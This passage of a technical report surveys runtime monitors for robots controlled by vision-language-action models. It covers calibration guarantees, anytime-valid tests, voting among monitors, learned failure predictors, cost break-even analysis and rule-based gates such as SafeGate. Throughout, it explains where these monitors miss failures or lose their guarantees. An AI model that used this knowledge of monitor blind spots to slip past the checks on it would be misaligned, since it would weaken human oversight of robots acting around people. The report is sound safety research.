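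In the test, the monitor using the camera on the robot's wrist raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs and detected 95.6 per cent of 320 failed runs. The monitor using a fixed camera raised no false alarms but detected only 46.2 per cent of the failed runs. The calibration limits false alarms but not missed failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that guaranteeing detection would require either data on failures or assumptions about what they look like.

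Developers who have examples of dangerous situations can instead set the alarm threshold so that no more than a chosen share of such situations would pass without a warning. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a driver warning system and a grasping robot. The method does not limit false alarms, but in many of the paper's set-ups they occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of safe situations.

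The number of examples limits how strict either guarantee can be. According to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the lowest miss rate that *N* unsafe examples can guarantee is 1/(*N* + 1). That rate is 3.8 per cent with 25 examples, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent would require 999 examples.

Small changes to the procedure can also weaken the guarantee. Scores may rise and fall during a normal task, so some developers let the threshold vary over time. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) does this with a band calibrated on whole runs, which preserves the limit on false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also tries a simpler version that calibrates each moment separately, but this loses the guarantee because every moment adds its own chance of a false alarm. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026)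 leaves out the small-sample correction (the "+ 1" in step 4), so it treats its false-alarm rate as approximate. With 20 calibration runs and a target of 5 per cent, omitting the correction could mean setting the threshold at the 19th-lowest peak instead of the 20th. A new successful run would then have a 2 in 21 chance, or 9.5 per cent, of causing a false alarm.

### When the calibration no longer fits

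Even if nothing changes, the 5 per cent is an average over all possible calibration sets. A developer with only 19 runs may get 19 unusually smooth ones. Suppose that one successful run in ten peaks above a certain score. The probability that all 19 calibration runs peak below that score is 0.9<sup>19</sup>, or 13.5 per cent. About one in seven monitors calibrated this way would therefore raise false alarms in more than 10 per cent of successful runs.

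The errors may also cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but a company with a large fleet could have many warnings fail at once. They found little clustering in two sets of real driving data.

The guarantee no longer applies when the environment changes, because new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The monitor may stop every run if a lamp fails and the darker images raise every score, or miss failures if a change lowers the scores of failing runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists sensor drift, worn hardware and different operator behaviour among the causes of such changes, and suggests recalibrating over time.

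Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrated five monitoring methods on successful runs in simulation and then tested them in changed scenes. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. When objects were moved in one group of tasks, four of the five methods scored about 0.50, the level of chance. In another group, the best method still scored 0.90 after the same kind of change, and nothing in the calibration indicated which result to expect.

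Recalibrating on deliberately altered runs helps somewhat. In *SAFECAST* (2026), Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues used runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are true. On a real robot arm controlled by the vision-language-action model π<sub>0</sub>, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.45 when they added the altered runs to the calibration data, and to 0.54 when they also used such runs to train the monitor. But flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the test runs failed. They acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee.

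### Tests that stay valid while the monitor runs

A threshold calibrated on 30-second runs does not guarantee any false-alarm rate for a ten-minute run, because the score has many more chances to exceed the threshold. An anytime-valid test limits the probability of a false alarm however long the run lasts, and it needs no calibration runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test to check whether a learned barrier function still describes the machine it is meant to protect.

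Their barrier function, *B*, is lower where the machine is safer, the opposite of the braking robot's *h*. It is never negative and is at least 1 outside the permitted region. It must not rise on average from one step to the next. If this condition holds, a machine that starts at *B* = 0.05 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever leaving the region. A barrier learned from data may violate the condition from the start, or stop satisfying it when the machine changes.

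The test works like a series of bets that *B* will rise. The monitor starts with an evidence value of 1 and chooses a stake λ before each step. After the step, it multiplies the evidence by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in *B*. With a stake of 10, a rise from 0.04 to 0.05 multiplies the evidence by 1.1, and a fall to 0.03 multiplies it by 0.9. The stake may not exceed 1/*B*, which keeps the evidence from becoming negative.

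If *B* does not rise on average, no staking strategy can make the evidence grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of the evidence ever reaching 1/α to at most α. For α = 5 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent even if the monitor checks after every step. Cao and colleagues raise the stake when recent increases in *B* have been steady and bet nothing when *B* has recently been falling.

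An alarm in this test means that the barrier function has probably stopped being valid. It does not predict an accident. The researchers simulated an oscillator with a barrier they had proved valid, then added a disturbance that invalidated it. The monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of a million runs, but none of the runs left the permitted region. The alarms were statistically correct, but stopping a robot in response to any of them would have been a false intervention.

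The tests also covered two systems with valid barriers, each run 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. With α at 5 per cent and a constant threshold, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9 per cent of runs. In another system, a neural network controlled the machine and the learned barrier was invalid from the start. Of a million runs of that system, 42.9 per cent left the permitted region, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.7 per cent.

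The test closest to a working robot used a simulated arm controlled by π<sub>0.5</sub>, another vision-language-action model. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack, with ten starting positions for each task. The researchers introduced six faults. Four rotated the arm's commands by 90 to 180 degrees, and one of these also suppressed small movements. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. This gave 180 faulty runs of up to 15 seconds. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. When an alarm went off, the monitor set the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

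Without stopping, 83 of the 180 runs were unsafe and 12 completed the task. With stopping, 19 were unsafe and 10 completed it. Stopping reduced the number of completed tasks by only two, but the faults had already caused nearly all the other runs to fail. All 12 completed tasks came from the 30 runs with the weaker push. The arm never left the box in any of those 30 runs, yet the monitor raised an alarm in 15 of them. Across all the faults, at least 54 of the 137 alarms stopped an arm that would have stayed inside the box. In some of the runs that remained unsafe, the arm left the box in under two seconds, before enough evidence had built up.

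The researchers got these results with a threshold that starts low and rises during the run, which makes early alarms more likely. They repeated the trial with two other thresholds.

| Threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs with stopping | Tasks completed with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low at the start | 27% | 137 | 19 | 10 |
| Constant | 10% | 131 | 40 | 10 |
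| High at the start | 10% | 63 | 65 | 12 |

The constant threshold produced almost as many alarms as the low starting threshold but left twice as many unsafe runs, because its alarms came later. The low starting threshold's earlier alarms come with a weaker guarantee. Although α was 10 per cent, the paper's theorem guarantees only that this threshold causes false alarms in at most about 27 per cent of runs.

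Even that limit applies only if the barrier is valid while the robot works normally. The researchers trained each barrier on 20 fault-free runs but did not prove it valid. The barrier also used 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate. In 30 fault-free runs, the monitor raised no alarms and the arm completed 26 tasks.

The evidence returns to 1 at the start of every run, so the limit applies to each run separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 100 runs at 10 per cent, α would have to be 0.1 per cent per run. The constant threshold would then rise from 10 to 1,000, and alarms would come even later.

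Stopping the arm does not fix the fault. When Cao and colleagues used data from a few extra runs to correct the commands for each fault, the arm completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the box once.

### How much testing a low rate requires

Thirty fault-free runs without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 10 per cent per run, with 95 per cent confidence. This limit comes from the rule of three, which says that if no event occurs in *n* independent runs, the rate is below about 3/*n* at that confidence level. If the true rate is *p* per run, the probability of seeing no event is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

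By the same rule, 30 detections out of 30 cannot establish with high confidence that a particular warning system misses fewer than 5 per cent of dangers. Conformal calibration can still guarantee a 5 per cent miss rate from 30 dangerous examples because, as Luo and colleagues explain, the guarantee is an average over the systems that different samples would have produced, some of which miss more.

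Under the rule of three, showing that a failure is very rare takes more hours of testing than anyone can carry out. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's definition of "extremely improbable" as a probability of 10<sup>-9</sup>, or one event in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Confirming MiR's figure of one dangerous failure in 2.5 million hours would take about 7.5 million hours. A single failure during the test would increase the hours needed by more than half, and developers may have to start again after a software update.

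Missed interventions should be measured per hazard rather than per hour, because a monitor can miss a hazard only when there is one. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of people who step into the robot's path takes about 300 such encounters without a miss. If one occurs every 100 hours, that means 30,000 hours of normal work. Engineers could stage 300 encounters in a few days, but the result would apply to the warehouse only if people there behave like those in the test.

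### Combining several monitors

Developers can also try to reduce errors by combining monitors. Suppose each monitor raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases and misses 5 per cent of hazards, and that their errors are independent. If either of two monitors can stop the robot, a hazard goes undetected only when both miss it, which happens in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of hazards, but false alarms nearly double. If both monitors must agree, false alarms almost disappear but misses nearly double, because one monitor's miss overrides the other's alarm. Requiring two of three monitors to agree reduces both kinds of error compared with a single monitor.

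| Who must raise the alarm | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, independent errors | Misses, with a shared fault in 1% of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single monitor | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% | 8.84% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.73% | 1.47% |

The last column shows the effect of a common cause. Each monitor misses 5 per cent of hazards, but in 1 per cent of hazards they all miss together, for instance because they share a dirty lens. Misses then rise more than fourfold with either-of-two monitoring and double with the two-of-three vote. Adding more monitors that use the same lens cannot bring the miss rate below 1 per cent. Accidents caused by a single faulty sensor are the extreme case of a common cause.

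Voting can even increase the miss rate. If three monitors each miss 5 per cent of hazards, and every missed hazard is missed by exactly two of them, a two-of-three vote misses 7.5 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If two monitors are each conformally calibrated to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and either can stop the robot, calibration guarantees only that the combined rate is at most 10 per cent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* makes no claim about the joint false-alarm rate of its two detectors, one of which is a vision-language model with no guarantee.

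Huang and colleagues measured the effect of adding a second camera. The wrist-camera monitor missed 4.4 per cent of failed runs and the fixed-camera monitor missed 53.8 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the two together would have missed about 2.4 per cent, but they missed 3.8 per cent. The fixed-camera monitor caught only two of the 14 failures that the wrist-camera monitor missed. Requiring both monitors to agree before raising an alarm eliminated the false alarms but cut detection to 45.6 per cent.

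A shared disturbance can also set off several monitors at once. The researchers added simulated blood to both cameras' images in 40 runs, and both monitors raised an alarm in every run. All 40 runs failed, so the alarms were correct. But if a smear on both lenses set off both monitors while the robot could still finish its task, requiring two alarms would not prevent a false intervention.

Separate sensors and different detection methods make shared faults less likely, but developers still have to measure how often the monitors fail together. To confirm the 0.25 per cent miss rate for two monitors directly, developers would need about 1,200 hazardous cases without a joint miss.

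## Simulation trials of monitors that learn to predict failure

Conformal calibration turns a score into an alarm, but developers first need a score that rises when a robot is about to fail. Researchers train monitors to compute such a score for robots controlled by vision-language-action (VLA) models. Their trials count any unfinished task as a failure, even if the robot just fumbles harmlessly until time runs out, and would count a run as a success if the arm hit a bystander but the robot still finished the task. Most of the trials took place in simulation, where failures are easy to collect.

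### What the monitors read

Before a VLA model outputs a movement, it turns the camera images and the instruction into long lists of numbers called internal activations. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a monitor that reads the activations in the model's last layer. When the researchers plotted activations from ten simulated tabletop tasks, the activations from failing runs clustered in one region, whatever the task. One run entered this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot. The researchers then trained a small neural network on successful and failed runs to convert activations into a failure score.

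They also tested the monitor on tasks left out of its training, because nobody can collect failures for every instruction a general-purpose robot may receive. They measured performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over four combinations of VLA model and task set, one version of the monitor scored 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. A simpler method, which measured how far the activations lay from stored examples, also scored 0.81 on familiar tasks but only 0.74 on new ones.

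Each training run has just one label, success or failure, and *SAFE* applies it to every moment of the run. If a robot picks up a carrot properly and then misses the bowl, *SAFE* labels the good grasp a failure too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a monitor with two comparisons. The monitor's highest score in a failed run had to exceed its highest score in a successful one, and its scores after the sharpest rise in a failed run had to be higher on average than those before it.

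This monitor was tested with three VLA models on two sets of simulated tasks and on a real robot arm. Its balanced accuracy was up to 11.7 per cent higher than that of the strongest earlier monitor of this type, and its alarms came close to the moment human annotators had marked as the start of the failure. The comparison also showed that monitors that only detect unfamiliar activations can do poorly on new tasks, because a new task looks unusual whether or not the robot is failing at it. With one VLA model, such a monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.67 on familiar tasks but 0.51 on new ones, which is hardly better than chance.

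A second signal is disagreement among possible actions. Many VLA models generate movements by a partly random process, so a monitor can draw several plans from the same camera image and compare them. Plans can differ widely even when the robot is not about to fail, since it may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measures whether the plans cluster around a few clear options or scatter. It combines this with a test for unfamiliar images, in which one neural network learns to copy the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on images from successful runs. The copy becomes less accurate on images unlike the ones it was trained on.

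FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals stay high over several planning steps, because robots often cope with an unfamiliar scene and may hesitate briefly in a normal run. It needs no failed runs for training. In five simulated and real environments, it was the most accurate and quickest of the methods the researchers compared.

Generating dozens of plans at every step can take too long on a working robot. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead compares plans the robot makes anyway. A VLA model usually plans a chunk of movements, and the robot carries out the first part before the model plans again. The unused part of the old plan overlaps in time with the new one, and a persistent mismatch between them suggests trouble. The monitor also checks for unfamiliar activations, and either signal can raise the alarm, whereas FIPER requires both. The monitor lengthened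 each planning cycle by only 1 to 2 per cent.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the monitor on six tasks with a real arm and on LIBERO-Plus, a large set of simulated tabletop tasks with added disturbances. Their main measure is the average time to detect a failure as a share of the run, averaged over alarm thresholds with different shares of true alarms. Lower scores are better, and an undetected failure counts as a full run. In simulation, the monitor scored 0.18 with one VLA model and 0.47 with another. A competing method that compares many sampled plans separated the first model's failures from its successes almost perfectly, but it scored a worse 0.31 because its alarms came later.

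These signals can all miss a robot that confidently does the wrong thing. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of stopping and ignoring the instruction. Such failures may be common. In simulated household tasks, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, found that 74 per cent of failures occurred in runs where the VLA model's uncertainty had been low.

The monitor uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what the cameras will show if the robot carries out its planned movements. The robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model planned 50 movements at a time, or five seconds of motion. Without the monitor, if an object slips from the gripper early in the plan, the arm carries on as though it were still holding it. The monitor compares each new image with the prediction, and when the two differ for long enough, the VLA model rewrites the rest of the plan.

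In tests with deliberate physical disturbances, this monitor detected 77.9 per cent of the disturbances early enough for a repair and raised false alarms in about 5 per cent of successful runs. A version whose predictions ignored the planned movements detected 48.6 per cent. On RoboCasa365, a set of tasks in simulated kitchens, robots with the full system succeeded in 36.1 per cent of runs, compared with 27.6 per cent when they replanned about equally often on a fixed schedule. Replanning when the monitor raised an alarm accounted for only 3.9 of the 8.5 percentage points gained. The rest came from a better way of rewriting plans and a memory of completed steps.

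In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fed a world model's predictions to a second network trained on successful and failed runs. The monitor's balanced accuracy was 0.94, 0.80 and 0.78 on three sets of simulated tasks, in which successful runs averaged about 250, 1,500 and 8,600 steps respectively. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers selected the false-alarm target that gave the best result for each set. For the longest tasks, the target was false alarms in 20 per cent of successful runs. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.76 for those tasks, compared with 0.72 for the best rival method.

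The monitor's accuracy also depended on which control program it had learned from. In tests on a real arm, a monitor trained on runs of the VLA model π<sub>0.5</sub> worked well on a simpler control program, with a ROC-AUC of 0.94. A monitor trained on the simpler program and tested on π<sub>0.5</sub> scored only 0.56. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π<sub>0.5</sub> sometimes recovers from mistakes, and that a monitor trained without examples of recovery may classify those mistakes as failures.

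The simplest signal is lack of progress. *RESCUE*, by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, includes a monitor that measures this by counting the planning steps since the robot's hand last moved by more than a centimetre. Apart from choosing a threshold, it needs no training.

### Restoring a run to try another response

An alarm helps only if the response to it improves the outcome. Liu and colleagues tested this at the first alarm by restoring the simulator to that moment and running it with and without a repair. Their best repair method turned a failure into a success in 16.9 per cent of cases and a success into a failure in 2.8 per cent. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made such comparisons throughout the run and added up the interventions' downsides.

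The researchers recorded 1,562 runs of two VLA models, OpenVLA-OFT and π<sub>0.5</sub>, on simulated tabletop tasks with a limit of 220 steps, and 262 runs failed. They saved the simulation every 8 or 10 steps and started 128,340 new branches from 10,083 of the saved states. Small random errors in the arm's movements made branches from the same state turn out differently. To check the method, they replayed 3,000 saved states with the original random numbers, and every replay reproduced the recorded movements exactly.

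Each branch tried one of two responses. In the first, the robot continued. In the second, a fixed script made the robot freeze, lower and open its gripper if it had been closing it, and back away before the VLA model resumed control. The script took 20 or 30 steps, which counted towards the original limit.

The researchers called a state recoverable if a response gave at least a 50 per cent chance of finishing the task in the remaining time. They ran four branches for each response, and 16 when the result was close. They then used a cautious estimate of the success rate so that a few lucky branches would not make a state look recoverable. The recoverability horizon is the last saved state in a run that meets this criterion.

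The main results come from LIBERO-Plus, where OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 runs. Only 14 of these failures contained a state from which the robot could recover by continuing. Adding the scripted recovery raised this number to 34. In the other 32, neither response met the criterion at any saved state, so the robot would have had no good way to finish the attempt even with a perfectly timed alarm.

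In runs where continuing could work at first, the median horizon, after which it no longer worked, was step 44 of 220. When the robot later dropped an object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a monitor that waited for the drop would have raised its alarm too late for the robot to recover by itself. Among the 13 failures with a horizon for both continuing and the scripted recovery, the horizon came a median of 40 steps later with the scripted recovery.

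Continuing succeeded partly because of the random errors the researchers had added. Without these errors, continuing repeated the original failure in all 61 runs that the simulator could replay exactly. The scripted recovery still worked from at least one state in 31 of those runs.

The same script did not help π<sub>0.5</sub>, for which each response made 25 of 55 failures recoverable. It did harm with OpenVLA-OFT, which the researchers had weakened by disturbing its movements. With moderate disturbances, the script reduced recoverable failures from 50 of the 51 failures to 43, and with stronger ones from 51 of 87 to 41. The script uses up time and may release an object that the robot was holding properly.

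The horizon therefore depends on the robot, its available responses and its deadline. In another test with π<sub>0.5</sub>, giving each branch a fresh time limit instead of the remaining steps changed whether 29 of 55 failures counted as recoverable. Recoverability can also return after it has been lost. In 8 of 20 failures that the researchers examined with more branches, the chance of success under the script fell and later rose.

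### Deriving the break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping a run early saves time even when the run is beyond recovery. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated whether the time saved outweighs the loss from stopping runs that would have succeeded. In their model, the monitor's alarm ends the attempt, somebody resets the scene, and the robot starts again. They measure losses in resets and count the time of a typical successful run as 0.1 resets, as if resetting the scene took ten times as long as the task.

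Let *p* be the share of attempts that fail without a monitor and *d* the share of those failures that the monitor detects. Each detected failure saves *S*, the cost of the remaining time until the deadline. The reset itself cancels out, because a failed attempt needs one anyway. If *c* is the cost of one step, *T*<sub>f</sub> the length of a failed run and *t*<sub>d</sub> the step at which the alarm comes, then

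*S* = *c*(*T*<sub>f</sub> − *t*<sub>d</sub>).

A false alarm costs more. It causes a reset that nobody needed, and the robot has to complete the task from the start, at an expected cost *C* that includes the chance of failing again. Against this, the interrupted run no longer needs its remaining time. If a false alarm comes at step *t*<sub>fa</sub> of a run that would have succeeded at step *T*<sub>s</sub>, its cost is

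*F* = 1 + *C* − *c*(*T*<sub>s</sub> − *t*<sub>fa</sub>).

If the monitor stops a share *f* of the attempts that would have succeeded, it saves *pdS* per attempt and loses (1 − *p*)*fF*. The two are equal at the break-even false-alarm rate:

*f*\* = *pdS* / ((1 − *p*)*F*).

For the progress counter on OpenVLA-OFT, a typical successful run took 97 steps, so each step counts as 0.1/97, or about 0.00103, of a reset. Failed runs lasted 220 steps and the alarm came at step 133 on average, which makes *S* = 0.00103 × 87 = 0.090. False alarms came at step 62 of runs that would have finished at step 116, and *C* was 0.297, so *F* = 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.24. A false alarm therefore cancels the savings from almost 14 detected failures.

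About 137 of every 1,000 attempts fail. The monitor detects 121 of these failures and saves 10.8 resets. This saving offsets 8.7 false alarms among the 863 attempts that would have succeeded, a rate of 1.01 per cent. The researchers had set the threshold to give false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, but the rate on new runs was 7.25 per cent. At that rate, the monitor raises about 63 false alarms, which add 78 resets.

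| | OpenVLA-OFT | π<sub>0.5</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail without a monitor | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures that the monitor detects | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average step of the alarm in failing runs | 133 | 129 |
| Saving per detected failure, in resets | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Cost per false alarm, in resets | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Affordable false-alarm rate per successful run | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Realised false-alarm rate per successful run | 7.25% | 7.04% |

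With OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor added 0.0835 resets to the cost of each completed task, an increase of about 28 per cent over never intervening. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.029 to 0.139. Allowing for the task variants all deriving from only ten basic tasks widens it to between 0.023 and 0.279, but the monitor still does worse than never intervening. The same is true if a typical run costs anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets instead of 0.1.

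Better detection would not have solved the problem. Even a monitor that identified every failure at the first step would lose more time than it saved if it raised false alarms in more than 2.8 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs with OpenVLA-OFT, or 2.0 to 2.4 per cent with π<sub>0.5</sub>. The limits are this low because a whole failed run takes only 0.23 times as long as a reset, and successful runs outnumber failed ones by more than six to one.

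### Why detection scores and costs disagreed

The researchers compared a progress counter, a monitor that looks for jerky movements, one that measures disagreement among sampled actions, and two versions of a monitor modelled on *SAFE*. Not every monitor ran under every condition, which left 15 combinations of monitor and condition. They evaluated each combination using five common measures, which were three versions of ROC-AUC, Seligmann and colleagues' detection-time score, and a check of whether alarms came before the recoverability horizon. The results were favourable to the monitors in 61 of 75 evaluations. However, acting on the alarms led to smaller losses than never intervening in none of the 15 combinations.

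ROC-AUC measures how well a monitor ranks runs, regardless of how many runs fail, how disruptive a false stop is or where the developer sets the threshold. A monitor can therefore rank runs well and still raise too many alarms at its chosen threshold. The version of *SAFE* in this trial was meant to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, but on tasks held out from training it did so in 26.5 per cent. It added about 0.5 resets per completed task. The monitor based on sampled actions had a false-alarm rate of 2.3 per cent, close to the highest rate acceptable even for an ideal monitor, and still did slightly worse than never intervening.

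Some of the high scores also had little to do with recognising failure. All 262 failed runs lasted the full 220 steps, while successful runs ended once the task was done, so a score that only counted elapsed time separated failed from successful runs perfectly. When the researchers compared only the early part of each run, the progress counter's ROC-AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Zhang and colleagues also used the highest score over each whole run, so run length may have inflated their ROC-AUC if their failed runs lasted longer.

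Doing better than random alarms on the cost measure is not good evidence that a monitor works. Five of the 15 combinations did better than the same number of alarms raised at random, but so did a deliberately reversed progress counter, in all four conditions where the researchers tried it. A rule that used no sensors and stopped any run still going at step 168 added only 0.0038 resets per completed task with OpenVLA-OFT, far less than the progress counter. A fake monitor that knew the outcome of each run in advance passed in every condition, so the cost measure does not reject every monitor.

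Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried to improve the result by having alarms trigger the scripted recovery instead of a reset. The added cost fell to between a third and a thirteenth of its previous value, because a false alarm no longer threw away the whole attempt. Still, on the two full-strength robots, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. They also tried choosing thresholds to minimise cost directly. In five of eight cases, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new runs.

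*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes a similar gap between prediction and prevention in software agents, which use language models for multi-step tasks. An intervention that rescues one run may disrupt another that was going well. Even perfect failure prediction would have raised the agents' success rate by at most 4 to 8 percentage points.

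### When failures are common or cause harm

A monitor is more likely to be worth using when the robot fails often. On the moderately weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, which failed in 34 per cent of runs, the monitor modelled on *SAFE* saved up to 0.043 resets per completed task. Across the weakened robots, it saved resets compared with never intervening in three of six evaluations.

The progress counter would still raise too many false alarms even if the robot failed more often. With the same detection rate and timing, the formula gives a maximum acceptable false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent if half of all attempts fail, and below 6.5 per cent even if nearly all do. The counter's actual rate was 7.25 per cent. False alarms also do more harm as the robot gets worse, because each one throws away a success when successes are rarer.

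The result depends much more on the consequences of a failure. In *RESCUE*, a failed run wastes time and needs a reset, but breaks nothing. To include harm, one can add the average harm per failure to the formula, both as a loss that a timely alarm may prevent and as a risk each time the robot tries again. The table shows the results for the progress counter on OpenVLA-OFT, with all other values as measured. The cases that include harm are hypothetical.

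| Attempts that fail | Average harm per failure, in resets | Share of harm prevented when the monitor detects the failure | Affordable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | None | – | 1.0% |
| 34% | None | – | 2.4% |
| 50% | None | – | 3.5% |
| 13.7% | 1 | Half | 5.9% |
| 13.7% | 1 | All | 10.9% |
| 13.7% | 10 | Half | 25.1% |

If detecting a failure always prevented harm, the monitor would break even at its realised rate of 7.25 per cent once the average harm per failure was equivalent to about 0.6 resets. Even rare accidents can raise the average to this level. An accident as harmful as 1,000 resets that happens in one failure out of 1,000 adds an average of one reset per failure. A monitor that is a nuisance when a robot stacks plastic bowls could therefore be worthwhile when the same robot handles boiling water.

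That conclusion depends on the alarm coming before the harm, which *RESCUE* did not test. The progress counter's alarm came at step 133 on average, long after most robots in the trial had grasped or dropped something. If alarms prevented only half the harm, the average failure would have to do as much harm as about 1.3 resets for the monitor to be worth using.

Costs on a real robot may also differ in other ways, because Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the costs for their simulated robots rather than measuring them in a workplace. They tested only one recovery script, and a better one could make more failures recoverable.

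Changing the price in the formula cannot solve the problem of injury, because the formula's detection rate describes unfinished tasks. A monitor trained to predict those may detect dangerous movements at a quite different rate. A run in which a robot swings a knife past someone's hand and then completes its task would count as normal behaviour in the training data. Seligmann and colleagues warn that robots working around people cannot rely solely on their monitor's predictions for safety.

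## Trials of monitors with written rules, and whether a robot's planner can contest them

Written rules can cover harm that a monitor trained on unfinished tasks would miss, because they state what the robot must not do during the task. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules for kitchen and tabletop work in *SAFEMANIP* and applied them to simulated runs of seven robot control models, most of them VLA models. The five models tested in RoboCasa365's kitchens each broke at least one rule in 29 to 42 per cent of their runs, including some in which they completed the task. When robots plated or served food, successful runs had more violations per opportunity than runs overall.

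Robots that completed more tasks were not necessarily safer. Three versions of one model, trained in different ways, completed between 17.8 and 54.7 per cent of their tasks, but all three committed about five violations for every 100 times a rule applied. In an exploratory test, a prompt listing eight kinds of hazard lowered the share of runs with a violation by only 6.7 percentage points, while the share of completed tasks fell from 43.9 to 6.9 per cent. These results support checking the rules outside the control model.

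### From a sentence to a violation

Consider the household rule "once the robot has picked up a glass, it must hold it steadily until it lets go". Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, expresses this as

□(grasped → (stable U released)).

The square means "always", the arrow means "if, then", and U means "until". Each of the three words stands for a condition that is true or false at any moment. Huang, Huynh and colleagues define these conditions using measurements taken 20 times per second. The robot has grasped an object when at least two fingers touch it and the gripper has closed far enough. The hold is stable as long as the object shifts less than 3 centimetres and turns less than about 17 degrees, relative to the gripper, between consecutive measurements.

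Software then translates the formula into an automaton, which has a few states and fixed rules for moving between them. This one starts in a waiting state, moves to a holding state when the robot grasps the glass, and returns to waiting when the robot releases it. If the glass slips 4 centimetres between two measurements during the hold, the automaton moves to a third state, which marks a violation. Each step takes little computation because the current state contains all the history needed to check the rule.

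The formula gives wrong verdicts when taken literally. "Until" requires the release to happen, so a run that ends with the glass still in the gripper counts as a violation. A glass that slips from the gripper onto the counter may count as released, which satisfies the rule. Contact readings also drop out for single measurements, which can look like releases. The researchers therefore split the rule in two. One part allows a run to end in the middle of a hold. The other requires evidence that the robot meant to let go, meaning that either the gripper was opening or something was already supporting the object. Similar repairs turned ten readable rules into 20 working ones, built from 52 conditions.

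The automaton cannot leave the violation state by itself and would miss a second slip, so the researchers added a recovery condition that resets it once the hold is stable again or has ended. Their monitor only scored recorded runs and never stopped a robot. On a working robot, the rule about the glass would raise an alarm only after the glass had slipped. Preventing the slip requires a condition that applies earlier, such as a ban on lifting until the grip is firm.

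### A gate for commands and a contract for plans

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a monitor with such early conditions. It is for robots whose planner, the program that breaks a task into actions, uses a large language model. SafeGate checks the command before planning starts, the plan before the robot moves, and the robot's state between actions.

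If someone asks the robot to bring hot coffee to their daughter, a language model lists the hazards of the action, the room and the person served, and notes missing information, such as the daughter's age. It then matches the hazards to human-written templates that draw on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. Under fixed decision rules, the system rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, asks the user a question if critical information is missing, and otherwise authorises the task.

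The templates supply a safety contract for an authorised task. Its guards must hold before particular actions, invariants must hold throughout the task, and abort conditions must never become true. In the coffee task, a guard might require the daughter to be seated before the robot hands over the cup. An invariant might require the cup to stay upright, and an abort condition might be a person stepping within half a metre of the moving robot.

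SafeGate first steps through the plan symbolically and tests the contract at each step. While the robot works, the monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, then invariants and abort conditions after it. If carrying a cup across the room counts as one action, the monitor detects a spill only when the robot arrives.

Obi and colleagues tested the command gate on a benchmark of 230 household and assistance tasks. They compared it with two general-purpose language models that judged each command directly, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two systems that apply rules written in advance.

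| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% |
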